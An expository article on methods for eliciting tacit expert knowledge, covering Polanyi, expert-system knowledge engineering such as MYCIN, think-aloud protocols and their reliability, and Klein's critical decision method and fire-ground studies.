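# Eliciting tacit expert knowledge through interviews, thinking aloud and paired dialogue

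## Tacit knowledge and the problem of building expert systems

Knowledge elicitation means drawing out what an expert knows, through interviews, tasks or observation, so that other people or a computer program can use it. Most of its methods date from the 1970s onward, when researchers began writing programs meant to match human specialists. People who design training courses also need to draw out expert knowledge, and more recently so do people who train and evaluate AI systems.

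This need is hard to meet because experts often cannot report what they know. Suppose a maintenance technician listens to a dead machine, passes over the parts that the manual lists first, and replaces a relay, after which the machine runs. When a trainee asks what pointed to the relay, the technician thinks about it and says that it was obviously the relay. Shadbolt's practical guide, *Eliciting Expertise*, uses the term "black box replies" for answers like this, which reveal none of the thinking behind a decision. It gives two typical examples, "I don't know how I do that" and "It is obviously the right thing to do".

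The technician draws on tacit knowledge, which a person uses in skilled work but has not put into words, and perhaps cannot. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, made the idea famous. His book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". We can pick out a familiar face among a million, but usually cannot say how. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) adds the examples of cyclists and swimmers, who may have no idea how they stay upright or afloat, or an entirely wrong idea, and can still cycle and swim. For anyone planning to interview an expert, the possibility of a wrong explanation matters as much as that of a missing one.

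Polanyi's explanation is that a skilled person attends to the whole (the face, the road ahead) and relies on many details without attending to them. If you look at your finger through a pinhole in a sheet of paper and move the finger towards you, it seems to swell. The paper hides the edges of the visual field, which you normally use, without noticing, to see the finger as a constant size.

Polanyi also cites an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who flashed nonsense syllables at people and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting the shock when those syllables appeared, yet could not identify them when questioned. Another psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the result for some years and, by Polanyi's account, accepted it in 1960. The experiment supports the claim that a person can know something without being able to tell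 it, but it tested a very simple association and does not show how much of a physician's or a technician's skill is of that sort.

### Why experts fall silent

The simplest reason experts leave knowledge out is that it seems too obvious to mention or nobody has asked about it. Shadbolt reproduces part of an interview with a geologist, who explains that grain size shows where a rock formed. Coarse crystals mean that it cooled slowly, deep in the earth, and fine ones that it cooled fast, near the surface. When the interviewer asks whether there are any alternatives to coarse and fine, the geologist adds that some rocks are glasses, which cooled so quickly that no structure is visible. The geologist could already put this knowledge into words but did not mention it until asked.

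Practice is another cause. A learner starts by deliberately following explicit steps, and after enough repetition the steps run without attention, a change that psychologists call automaticity. In Polanyi's example, a beginner memorizes a driving manual and tries to follow it, and as skill grows the text moves to the back of the driver's mind. Kochevar and Johnson write in *Problem Solving is What You Do When You Don't Know* that people who develop such skills typically lose the ability to tell others what they do. Shadbolt reports that knowledge engineers like to say the expert has "compiled" the knowledge, as readable code is compiled into machine instructions that run fast but that hardly anyone can read. Such experts may attribute a complex decision to a hunch when it rests on many remembered cases. Because the steps were once in words, there is some hope of recovering them.

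The last possibility is that the skill never had a verbal form. Polanyi believed this of a good deal of knowledge. He wrote that what university students learn in practical classes about identifying rocks, plants and diseases "cannot be put into words, nor even conveyed by pictures". He considered the objection that a teacher who passes on a skill must be able to put it into words. He answered that pupils discover by their own effort what the teacher could not tell them, and afterwards cannot put it into words either.

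This claim is disputed, and one of Polanyi's own examples shows why. A cyclist who tips to one side must steer into a curve on that side. If *α* is the angle of imbalance, *v* the speed and *r* the radius of the curve, then *r* should be proportional to *v*²/*α*. This formula describes what the cyclist does, although the cyclist did not supply it. Polanyi is surely right that nobody learns to ride by memorizing the formula. But the example supports only the claim that the expert cannot state the knowledge, not the stronger claim that nobody could. The difference matters in practice because a formula worked out by an observer may be all that the builder of a bicycle-riding machine needs, while a riding instructor can do little with it. Later writers, including the sociologist Harry Collins, have divided tacit knowledge into kinds according to why it is hard to put into words.

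These cases look much the same in an interview, because an expert may shrug in all of them. The analyst, who runs the elicitation session, can tell them apart only by trying a better question or a different task and seeing whether the expert can then say more. One failed interview is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge cannot be put into words.

### Expert systems and the bottleneck

The problem became urgent in computer science. Early artificial intelligence research looked for general problem-solving principles that would work for any task. In the early 1970s a different view gained ground under the slogan "in the knowledge lies the power". Its leading advocate, Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University, observed that experts perform well because they know a great deal about their field and use strategies specific to it. He concluded that programs would need the same knowledge and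 strategies. This led to the expert system, which Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) define in *Expert Systems* as a program that uses substantial knowledge of a specific area of expertise to solve problems.

Most expert systems held that knowledge as if-then rules: if certain conditions hold, then draw a certain conclusion or take a certain action. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s for diagnosing infections and advising on treatment, is the standard example. One of its rules, put into everyday words, runs like this:

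> IF the sample came from the patient's blood,
> and the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test),
> and it is rod-shaped,
> and it grows without oxygen,
> and it entered the body through the gut,
> THEN it is probably *Bacteroides* (certainty 0.9).

The inference engine, a separate part of the program, compares such rules with the facts of a case and draws conclusions. One rule's conclusion can satisfy another rule's condition. Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984), in *Knowledge Engineering*, show how a user entered this rule into the 1974 version of MYCIN. The user typed four conditions in near-English and rated the conclusion at 9 on a scale of 1 to 10. MYCIN split "gram negative rod" into separate conditions for stain and shape, printed the resulting five-condition rule, and prompted the user to approve it.

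The typing was easy enough, but somebody first had to find out that these five facts together point to *Bacteroides*. This was the job of the knowledge engineer, who elicits an expert's knowledge and writes it in a form a program can use. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) calls this work an art and lists acquiring the knowledge among its important technical problems, alongside representing it and using it to build lines of reasoning.

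He and others came to call acquisition the bottleneck of the whole field. Buchanan and Shortliffe trace the difficulty to DENDRAL, an earlier Stanford program that worked out the structure of organic molecules. Its programmers first wrote chemical facts straight into the code. The atomic weight of carbon, for instance, was inside a function called WEIGHT, so adding an element or isotope meant changing the function. To fit the program into a small memory, they included only the knowledge they thought it would need, and new test cases kept revealing omissions. They learned to store facts apart from the code that used them, and MYCIN's builders did the same with their medical rules, expecting this to simplify acquisition. Buchanan and Shortliffe write that it did, "but not to the extent we had hoped". Adding a rule came to take only minutes, but deciding what the rule should be was still slow.

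That part was slow for several reasons. A knowledge engineer by definition knows far less about the field than the expert does, so the two misunderstand each other. The vocabulary an expert uses with a novice is probably too coarse for solving hard problems. No one can specify all the required knowledge at the outset, so MYCIN's team had to repeatedly add rules, run cases and correct the rules. Gavrilova and Andreeva (2012), in *Knowledge elicitation techniques in a knowledge management context*, stress that experts are busy and expensive, and that some lack the motivation, opportunity or ability to share what they know. Shadbolt adds that the knowledge for one system may be spread across several experts, and that experts do not always agree. Meanwhile, the rest of the system was becoming reusable. MYCIN's builders made a general version, EMYCIN, that could take rules for other fields, but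 each new field still needed its own experts and months of interviews.

Few expert-system projects examined an assumption behind their work. Stefik and Conway (1982), in *Towards the Principled Engineering of Knowledge*, wrote that the usual approach took for granted that the knowledge exists, and that one can find an expert who has it and can articulate it with a knowledge engineer's help. Neither part of the assumption strictly held in their own work on new methods for designing computer chips.

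D'Agapeyeff, writing from a company that built expert systems, grants in *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems* that researchers' pessimism about elicitation may often be correct but denies that it always is. Elicitation may be fairly simple, rather difficult or virtually impossible, depending on the expert and the expertise. This variation fits the different reasons experts leave knowledge unstated. A business procedure that an employee can recite when asked is easier to elicit than the skill of reading a lung X-ray, which medical students, as Polanyi notes, struggle for weeks to learn.

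### The first interviews and their faults

Almost everyone who sets out to elicit knowledge begins with an interview. In the loosest form, the knowledge engineer has no detailed agenda, but asks the expert to talk about the work and follows up whatever seems interesting. This builds rapport, gives a newcomer a broad view of the field, and lets the expert describe things in familiar terms. It also wastes time, because experts dwell on topics whose importance they exaggerate. Coverage is patchy, and the notes may be incoherent, especially when they come from several people.

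The content of experts' answers was a more serious worry than their untidiness. Experts tend to teach when they face a novice, so they give the textbook account of the task, which may have little to do with how they now perform it. System builders were apt to accept this account. Neale (1988), in *First generation expert systems*, a review of the methods then in use, finds that they often overvalued textbooks and experts' claims about how they solve problems. Shadbolt describes a related problem, in which an expert makes a valid decision and then gives a spurious justification for it. If the justification is fluent, the engineer writes it into the program as a rule, whereas an answer of "I don't know" would at least have shown that something was missing.

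Other answers were true but incomplete. An expert who says "in that case I would do this" usually has normal circumstances in mind and does not list them. The geology interview, for example, yields the rule that a rock with large grains formed deep underground, but Shadbolt warns that such rules may need refining in later sessions. In a free conversation, the talk has usually moved on before anyone asks when a rule applies. Shadbolt's remedy is a planned interview in which the engineer goes through the rules one by one, using a fixed set of probes for each. Probes are prepared questions meant to bring out what the expert would not mention unasked, such as "When would you do that?", "Is it always the case?" and "What if this condition did not hold?"

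The rule format itself introduced errors, even when everything the expert said was correct. Engineers often chose the format before they met the expert, then asked for "the rules", whether or not the expertise took that form. Suppose an expert sees symptoms A, B and C and takes actions X, Y and Z. An engineer with if-then rules in mind may record three of them: if A then X, if B then Y, if C then Z. But the expert may have recognised the combination of A, B and C as one particular fault, which X, Y and Z together cure. The two readings lead to the same actions in every case of that fault, but they differ when A and B appear with a new symptom, F. The program will then do X and Y and add something for F, while the expert might see a different fault and do none of those things.

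By the end of the 1980s, outsiders had begun to study the interviewers themselves. Forsythe and Buchanan (1989), in *Knowledge acquisition for expert systems*, used anthropological methods to observe elicitation and found problems in both the conceptual approach and the interviewing technique. Agarwal and Tanniru (1990), in *Knowledge Acquisition Using Structured Interviewing*, note that the interview was still widely used, especially in business, despite many newer techniques.

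### What an analyst can work from

In *Eliciting knowledge from experts*, Hoffman, Shadbolt and colleagues sort the many newer techniques into analyses of the tasks an expert usually performs, interviews, and contrived tasks that the expert would not meet at work. All the techniques draw on some mixture of what experts say while they work, what they say afterwards, and what they do.

Commentary given during the work is closest in time to the thinking. The expert comments while solving a problem, or a second expert provides the commentary, which Shadbolt calls shadowing. Steps that have become automatic may still go unmentioned. Talking may also disturb the work, as when Polanyi's pianist attends to his fingers and can no longer play.

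Asking experts about a task after they finish it doesn't interfere with their performance. An analyst can stop, go back and ask about a single moment, often using a recording, and can bring in other experts to criticise what they see. But the account then depends on memory, and the delay gives the expert time to find a respectable reason for a decision they reached in some other way.

Analysts can study what experts do, including the order in which they check things, how they group examples, and what they decided in past cases. This evidence can show a skill that the expert cannot describe at all. But the analyst then has to infer the reasons for the expert's decisions, and more than one line of reasoning will usually fit them.

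## Thinking aloud while solving a problem

An analyst can ask an expert to think aloud, saying whatever comes to mind while solving a problem. The transcript, called a think-aloud protocol, shows what the expert noticed and in what order, which ideas they dropped, and where they hesitated. Much of the procedure is meant to keep the expert from explaining the work. Ericsson and Simon (1980), the psychologists who gave the method its theory, argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* that researchers can trust what people say while thinking aloud far more than their answers to the question "Why did you do that?"

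### Running a session

Van de Wiel (2017), in *Examining expertise using interviews and verbal protocols*, advises choosing a problem that calls for the same thinking as the expert's real job. The problem should also be fairly hard. Physicians retrieve what they need for a routine case automatically but work through a difficult one analytically, so a difficult case gives them more to talk about. The analyst must also know enough to understand what the expert says. Hoffman (2005), in *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis*, recalls studying the basic concepts of terrain analysis before interviewing interpreters of aerial photographs, because it made no sense to spend an expert's time on questions like "What is limestone?"

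Most people feel odd talking to themselves in front of a stranger, so the session opens with a warm-up on an unrelated task. The analyst might ask the expert to multiply 17 by 45 in their head while saying their thoughts aloud. A good attempt sounds like "seven forty-fives, 315, and 450, 765". If the expert says "I'm using the method I learned at school", the analyst explains that this describes the thinking instead of voicing it, and asks for another try. *Investigating the Comparative Suitability of Traditional and Task-Specific Think Aloud Training* (2019), a study of golfers, notes that warm-ups vary. Some researchers use standard exercises, while others give examples from the task itself, which may hint at what the analyst hopes to hear.

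The analyst then presents the real problem with a neutral instruction: "Say everything that goes through your mind, as if you were alone in the room, and don't try to explain it to me." Sitting out of the expert's line of sight helps the session feel less like a conversation. The recording should capture the screen or object as well as the voice, so that the analyst can tell later what "this one" referred to.

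If the expert falls silent for about fifteen seconds, the analyst says only "keep talking." This reminder seems to do little harm. Ericsson and Simon cite a mental multiplication experiment in which Dansereau and Gregg urged their subject to talk after every long silence. They found no reliable difference in speed between thinking aloud and working silently, but they tested only one person.

Afterwards someone transcribes the recording word for word, including the pauses. The analyst divides the transcript into single statements and gives each a code from a short list, such as observation, hypothesis or action. A second person should code some of the transcript independently, because an analyst with a theory about how the expert works tends to read it into the transcript. Coding takes far longer than the session itself, which counted against the method when researchers compared it with interviews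 and sorting tasks.

### From a transcript to two rules

Suppose that a plant adviser thinks aloud while looking at a customer's tomato plant. This invented transcript has eight segments, including a silence:

| Segment | Code |
|---|---|
| "Right, yellow leaves, low down." | observation |
| "Veins still green." | observation |
| "Top's fine." | observation |
| "So not iron." | rejected hypothesis |
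| (six seconds of silence) | none |
| "And they're giving it tomato feed every week." | observation |
| "Magnesium, then." | conclusion |
| "I'd spray it with Epsom salts." | action |

Epsom salts contain magnesium, so the action fits the conclusion. From these segments the analyst writes two rules:

> IF the lower leaves are yellow with green veins and the top leaves are healthy,
> THEN rule out iron deficiency.
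>
> IF the lower leaves are yellow with green veins, iron deficiency is ruled out, and the plant gets tomato feed every week,
> THEN diagnose magnesium deficiency and spray with Epsom salts.

The adviser stated neither rule. The analyst inferred both by assuming that whatever the adviser mentioned before a conclusion was a reason for it. But the adviser said "So not iron" straight after "Top's fine", and the healthy top may have been the only reason. That would fit the textbook knowledge that a shortage of iron shows first in the youngest leaves. If so, the first rule has two unnecessary conditions and will fail to rule out iron in a plant with a healthy top whose lower veins have also turned yellow.

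The condition about feeding is a bigger guess. Tomato feed is rich in potassium, which makes it harder for a plant to take up magnesium, so the adviser may have treated the weekly feed as evidence of a magnesium shortage, or may only have been checking that the plant was not starved in general. Both readings fit this plant, but a weekly feed low in potassium would meet the condition only under the second. During the six seconds of silence, the adviser may have considered a virus and dismissed it, in which case the rules lack a test that the adviser carried out.

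The analyst can settle some of this by asking afterwards or by presenting another plant that differs in one respect. The PARI interview, in which one expert poses a problem for another, combines thinking aloud with set questions at each step. However, asking questions during the work has a drawback, which Ericsson and Simon's theory explains.

### What people can report

Ericsson and Simon's central claim is that people can report what is in working memory (which they call short-term memory), the small store that holds whatever a person is attending to. It holds perhaps four familiar items. New items displace old ones, only some of which reach long-term memory first. When someone multiplies 17 by 45, the numbers 7, 45 and 315 all pass through working memory, so the person can say them. But nobody can report how they looked up a sum like 3 plus 4, because the answer comes from long-term memory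 with no steps in between. Similarly, recognising a familiar face may take a tenth of a second, and only the result reaches working memory.

Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbalisation, according to what has to happen between having a thought and speaking it:

- **Level 1.** The thought is already in words or numbers, as in mental arithmetic, and the person simply says it. This should neither slow the work nor change it.
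- **Level 2.** The thought has some other form, such as an image, and the person puts it into words. This may slow the work, but the sequence of thoughts should stay much the same.
- **Level 3.** The person has to process the thought further, by picking out only certain kinds of information, drawing an inference or giving an explanation. This can change the thinking itself.

Asking people for their reasons belongs to Level 3 because they often do not attend to those reasons while they act. To answer, they must bring new information into working memory, which can then influence what they do next.

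Experiments with the Tower of Hanoi show the effect. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Gagné and Smith (1962) required some players to give a reason for every move. These players needed fewer moves in practice and did much better on a harder puzzle afterwards. Wilder and Harvey (1971) found the same reduction in moves when players gave their reasons silently, so the benefit came from looking for reasons and not from speaking.

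Plain thinking aloud has no such effect. Karpf (1973) gave people problems in which they had to work out which feature of a pair of letters mattered. The 40 who thought aloud solved about as many as the 20 who worked silently, but took about 50% longer, as expected at Level 2.

An analyst eliciting knowledge wants to record how the expert normally works, so an improvement in performance is as unwelcome as a decline. An unpublished study by Baranowski (1975), which Ericsson and Simon describe, suggests that questions can alter skilled judgment too. Psychologists judged clinical profiles on two occasions, and on the second the experimenter asked some of them to explain their thinking. Those who explained took two or three times as long as in silence. Their judgments were also less consistent between the two occasions than those of the silent group, which suggests that they had changed how much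 weight they gave each cue.

Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) tested the theory on a much larger scale in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* They pooled 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke during a task with people who did it silently. Thinking aloud had no detectable effect on performance (a correlation of −0.03), but people who described or explained their thoughts performed significantly better than those who worked silently. Both groups who spoke tended to take longer.

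Thinking aloud can affect performance on some tasks even if its average effect is near zero. Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993) found that it hindered people on puzzles that depend on sudden insight. People can also get equal scores by taking different steps. Newell and Simon (1972) compared the steps people took in logic proofs and found that seven people thinking aloud had explored essentially the same paths, including dead ends, as 64 people working silently.

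### Can people report the causes of their judgments?

Even if thinking aloud doesn't disturb the work, what people say about it may be false. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people often cannot report what caused their judgments. Their title reverses Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell.

In one of their experiments, 52 passers-by in a shop chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings, which were in fact identical. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked directly whether it had mattered, nearly everyone said no, often with a worried glance.

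In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later named an example from each of several categories, such as detergents. Learning the pair "ocean–moon" made them more likely to answer "Tide", an American brand. Across eight such tests, the word pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs, but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said that their mother used Tide, or that they liked the box.

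Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked what caused their response judge what would plausibly cause it, rather than recalling their thinking. If so, outsiders should guess the same causes, and Nisbett tested this with Nancy Bellows. Women read a job applicant's file in which the experimenters varied five details, such as whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated how each detail had affected their opinion, while other women, who had not seen the file, guessed how such details would affect them. The two groups gave very similar answers. Both were accurate about judgments of the applicant's intelligence, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.98 with the true effects. But the readers' reports of what had made them like her were inaccurate, with a correlation of −0.31. Critics who reanalysed the data, however, found evidence that the readers had some access to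 their own reasons.

An analyst can check an expert's reasons by comparing them with those of a colleague who never saw the case. If the reasons match, the expert may be repeating what everyone in the field believes about such cases.

Ericsson and Simon replied that in most of these experiments, researchers asked people for information that had never been in their working memory. A student who learned the word pairs cannot remember how they would have answered without them. In other experiments, researchers asked too long after the event, or worded the question so that people could answer without trying to remember anything.

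The two sides also interpret a 1931 experiment differently. Norman Maier asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to hold at once. When they were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and they soon thought of making a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, which Nisbett and Wilson took as evidence that people do not know what influenced them. Ericsson and Simon pointed out that everyone who described reaching the solution in several steps did mention the hint. Those who did not mention it said the answer had come all at once, as it would if they had recognised it without intermediate steps.

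Reports made during a task are much more accurate. Dulany and O'Connell (1963) had people state a rule each time they sorted a card. On all but 11 of 34,408 trials, they followed the rule they stated.

The disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Nisbett and Wilson grant that people know what they are attending to, what they plan, and often the intermediate results of their thinking. They also grant that their studies do not show that people could never report causes accurately. They expect good reports where a field teaches explicit rules, as when a mechanic decides between ignition and carburettor trouble, but they suspect that the mechanic is reciting the rules rather than observing his own thinking. If so, a knowledge engineer would get only the textbook account. Ericsson and Simon accept that people asked for general explanations often make them up. They also admit that they can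 only speculate about what Nisbett and Wilson's subjects had attended to, since nobody recorded it. On both views, it is better to ask an expert "What did you notice?" than "Why did you decide that?"

### Thought that is visual, fast or automatic

Describing some visual memories can impair them, an effect Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990) called verbal overshadowing. They showed people a film of a staged bank robbery, then had some of them write a description of the robber while others did an unrelated writing task. In their first experiment, those who had described him were 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up.

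Later studies mostly found smaller effects, so Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues repeated the work in 31 laboratories for a *Registered Replication Report* (2014), using the original film and line-up. Participants spent five minutes describing the robber or listing countries and capitals, then 20 minutes on a crossword. They then picked one of eight faces or said that the robber was not there. Describing him reduced correct choices by only 4 percentage points. Before anyone had analysed these results, one laboratory noticed that the tasks were in the wrong order. In the original first experiment, participants gave the description after the 20-minute delay. When 22 laboratories repeated the study in that order, they all found a drop, and the overall drop was 16 percentage points.

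So the effect is real but depends heavily on timing. Describing the robber may have made people more cautious rather than impaired their memory. When those who had described him made a mistake, they were less likely than the others to pick a wrong face and more likely to say that he was absent.

*Why Do Words Hurt?* (Chin and Schooler, 2008) lists similar effects for colours, music and voices, which suggests a risk for experts who judge by eye or ear. But describing a face from memory differs from talking about something in view. Ericsson and Simon cite an experiment in which people who described scenes while looking at them recognised them better afterwards. A cautious analyst would let a radiologist give a verdict on an X-ray before asking for a description.

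More often, visual or automatic thinking leaves a gap in the transcript. The psychologist Karl Duncker wrote that a protocol is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". De Groot, who had chess grandmasters think aloud over positions, observed that they tended to leave out the information that led them directly to a move. In a study by Ruger (1910), people could solve a mechanical puzzle several times and still give only a sketchy account of the steps. Practice makes this worse, because automatic steps bypass working memory. People also tend to stop talking when a problem strains them most, so a protocol contains the least detail about the steps an expert finds easiest and hardest.

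An analyst can get experts to say more by having them tell someone else which piece to move, since they then have to put each move into words. But people who work this way also plan more and try fewer moves, so the fuller transcript records a somewhat different way of solving the problem.

Some judgments made by eye are easy to put into words. Hoffman describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by looking towards the city centre and counting how many floors of the buildings were visible. If the tenth floor was still hidden at ten in the morning, pilots would not take off until after lunch. No manual contained this rule, but counting floors is slow and deliberate enough for the forecaster to notice doing it.

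## Questions about remembered incidents

A fire officer deciding whether to pull a crew out of a burning house cannot stop to think aloud, and an analyst cannot schedule a visit to coincide with a fire. For work like this, the analyst has to ask about decisions afterwards. The best-known way to do this is the critical decision method, an interview that goes over one remembered incident several times with different probes. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed it in the mid-1980s for the US Army, which wanted to know how experienced people decide under time pressure. They adapted the critical incident technique, which John Flanagan had described in 1954 as a way of collecting accounts of real events at work.

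### Going over the incident several times

The analyst first helps the expert choose an incident. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) recommends a recent one, usually from the past three months, that someone with less experience might have handled badly. An expert and a competent beginner may do the same things on a routine job, so the expert's extra knowledge does not show. Mistakes are also useful because they show what the expert needed to know but didn't.

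Such incidents are not a fair sample of the job. Because vivid events come to mind easily, they seem more common than they are, and an analyst cannot use the stories to estimate how often a problem occurs. A program built only from these stories might have rules for exploding sewers but few for kitchen fires. Klein and MacGregor accept this limit and leave routine cases to ordinary task analysis, which lists the steps of a job.

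On the first pass, the expert tells the story from beginning to end, and the analyst interrupts as little as possible. On the second, they build a timeline, often with a sketch map. In Hoffman's shortened version, the analyst then goes back over the timeline with the expert and asks for corrections and additions. The analyst also marks the decision points, which are moments when the expert could have done something else, whether or not it felt like a choice.

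People partly reconstruct an event when they recall it, and an interviewer's question can change what they remember. Loftus and Palmer (1974) showed students a film of a car crash and asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" or "hit" each other. A week later, 16 of the 50 who had heard "smashed" remembered broken glass, which the film did not show, compared with 7 of the 50 who had heard "hit". An analyst who asks a fire officer when the smoke turned black may therefore add black smoke to the officer's account. It is better to ask what the officer could see. Fire departments sometimes keep a timed record of an incident, which the analyst can use to check the timeline.

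The third pass takes the decision points one by one. Hoffman's version supplies the first of these probes, and the others come from the guide that Klein's team used with fire officers:

- "What information did you need or use to make this judgment?" This asks for cues. If the answer is "the smoke", the analyst goes on to its colour, its amount and how fast it was changing.
- "What was the command objective?" Officers' goals can shift during a fire, for instance from putting it out to getting people out, and the same cue then calls for a different action.
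- "What other options were considered?" This brings out the options that the expert rejected, and the reasons against them.
- "How might a less experienced officer have behaved differently?" Experts may find their own choice too obvious to explain but can readily describe how a beginner would get it wrong.

With Nisbett and Wilson's findings in mind, Klein's team asked officers what they had seen, heard and thought at a particular moment, and avoided asking just "why?" But they also included the question "How was this option selected?" in their guide and told interviewers to look for a rule. Officers' answers to that question deserve less weight than their reports of what the smoke looked like.

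In the last pass, the analyst asks "what if" questions, such as what would have happened if a detail had been different or the expert had not acted. One captain had sent a hose crew through the front door of a burning house, which seemed to be standard procedure. The interviewers asked about going round the back and spraying through the windows, which might have been faster. The captain had never considered it, but explained at once that water from the back would drive the fire further into the house. The captain then added that the back might be right if nobody was inside, if the house was not worth saving, or if driving the fire outwards would endanger neighbouring houses. A knowledge engineer who had stopped at the first answer would have written a rule without any of these conditions.

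### A chemical plant fire, decision by decision

One of the incidents that the team collected took place at a factory that made paint thinner. The chief in charge of hazardous materials recognised the address from a fire ten years earlier, and set out before anyone officially called him. He arrived to find storage tanks close to the flames. The account of the interview yields this table:

| Decision | Cues | Reason | Likely novice error |
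|---|---|---|---|
| Aim a hose at the roof | Roofing material that contained tar | Burning tar could spread the fire to other buildings | None given, but the first crews had protected two sides of the plant and not the roof |
| Cool the tanks with water and hold back the foam | Tanks of flammable liquid exposed to the heat | Hot tanks might explode, and water cools them best | Using foam at once, or foam and water together, which dilutes the foam |
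| Stop the water and start the foam | Heat waves and steam from the tanks, their swelling, the sound of water hitting them, their warmth to the hand | Cool tanks were unlikely to explode, and foam would smother the fire | None given |
| Call crews back to clear the basement next door | Explosion-meter readings taken during the clean-up | Foam and flammable liquid had drained into it | Failing to watch where the liquid went, which was the chief's own mistake |

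In the third decision, the chief said that he knew when the tanks were cool enough but couldn't explain how to judge it: "It's just like cooking." Yet when questioned, he named several things he looked at, listened to or felt. A trainee who knows these cues knows what to pay attention to, but can't tell from them how much shimmer above a tank is too much. The chief may have been right that he couldn't put that into words.

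The gaps in the last column show where to ask more questions. For example, the analyst could ask what a chief would see after switching to foam too early, and whether there would still be time to go back to water.

### Recognising a situation instead of comparing options

*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) covers 32 incidents, including the factory fire. The researchers interviewed 26 officers, who had an average of 23 years' experience, for about two hours each and identified 156 decision points. They doubted that anyone at a fire had time to list the options, weigh them against each other and pick the best, as in the textbook account of a decision. They predicted that commanders would compare just two options.

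The fire officers compared options at only 18 of the 156 decision points. At another 11 they faced something unfamiliar and had to devise an action. At the remaining 127, or 81%, they recognised the situation and knew what to do. They rarely matched the situation to one particular fire. An officer who had seen hundreds of house fires had a general idea of how they go, and single cases no longer stood out. In one of the three exceptions, a chief noticed a billboard above a burning roof, remembered another that had fallen, and ordered the crowd back.

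Eight of the 18 comparisons came from a single week-long fire at an oil pumping station. The firefighters, from six small towns, had never seen a fire like it, and they argued over what to do until they brought in consultants who had. Without that fire, the share falls to 10 of 134. Experience therefore seems to make comparison unnecessary.

The percentage depends on what counts as a decision point. The team counted one wherever they could name a second option. When the officer couldn't think of one, they asked what a foolish novice might have done or suggested an option themselves. A stricter definition that counted only moments when a competent colleague might have acted differently would probably give a higher share of decisions made by comparing options. Officers may also have briefly compared two options and forgotten doing so. But the interviewers first probed for deliberate comparison,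 and the officers firmly denied it. The incidents had also been chosen for their difficulty, which should have produced more deliberation than ordinary work.

Klein and colleagues drew the recognition-primed decision model from these interviews. In this model, the decision maker uses cues to recognise a situation as typical of some kind. This recognition gives them a sense of which goals are realistic, what to watch, what should happen next, and what one usually does. Klein and MacGregor describe three forms of the process.

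In the simplest case, the commander acts immediately. A captain dealing with a fire in an apartment building's clothes chute saw flames rolling along the fourth-floor ceiling, realised that the fire had escaped the chute, and called for more crews to evacuate the building.

If there is time, the commander first imagines carrying out the action. In one incident, the leader of a rescue squad found an injured driver trapped in a car whose roof was almost severed. Other firefighters were shouting for the hydraulic tool used to force open doors. He pictured lifting the man out through the top, including how they would angle his body and support his back, and went through it again before giving the order.

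In the third form, the commander imagines the action, finds a problem, and modifies the action or moves on to the next one. A woman was lying semi-conscious and face down across the metal supports of a highway sign. The lieutenant thought of the standard harness, but it fastened at the front, and turning her over would endanger her and his crew. A rescue strap had the same drawback. He tried to think of another way to use the strap, found nothing simple enough to explain to the crew, and settled on a ladder belt, which buckles from behind. He decided in less than a minute and never compared one option with another.

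The rescue also shows that people who decide this way can miss a flaw in their plan or a better option. Ladder belts are made to fit firefighters in thick coats, so the woman slid through. A crew on a ladder below caught her. The lieutenant realised only afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. The model describes how experienced people decide, and Klein and MacGregor do not claim that those decisions are always the best possible.

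If the model is right, an analyst should spend less time asking why the expert preferred one action to another and more asking how they knew what sort of situation it was. The answers can be specific. At a plastics factory, the officers expected the smoke to turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds of the water reaching the heart of the fire. When it stayed dark, they concluded that the fire was burning further inside. That gives a trainee a cue and a time limit. The roof of the same factory felt spongy, which meant that the fire was underneath, but Klein and colleagues saw no way to describe that feeling to someone who had not walked on both sound and weakened roofs. Klein and MacGregor admit that cues are hardest to elicit for these fast, recognition-based decisions.

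### Stories told after the outcome

One fire captain led his crew into a house and sprayed the flames at the back, but the flames kept returning, and the room was unusually hot and quiet. He had no idea what was happening but ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. The captain attributed his decision to a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues inferred that he had reacted to a mismatch, since a fire that hot should have been noisy and should have responded to the water.

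Their explanation is plausible, but the captain was describing a fire from ten years earlier and knew how it had ended. Knowing an outcome changes what people remember having thought. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth (1975) asked students how likely various outcomes were. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. The captain may likewise remember the heat and the quiet because they explain the collapse, and may have forgotten other times when a room felt wrong and nothing happened. Such a feeling is a good guide only where experience has given the expert reliable feedback.

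Klein's team recorded when each piece of information had become available, to help keep an officer's later knowledge out of the account of an earlier decision. They could also compare two officers' versions of the same fire. These checks don't help if the expert cannot reconstruct the sequence at all. Another captain, who had also left a building minutes before its floor gave way, remembered "a strange feeling like being totally alone". In three interviews about different fires, the team never got a step-by-step account from him.

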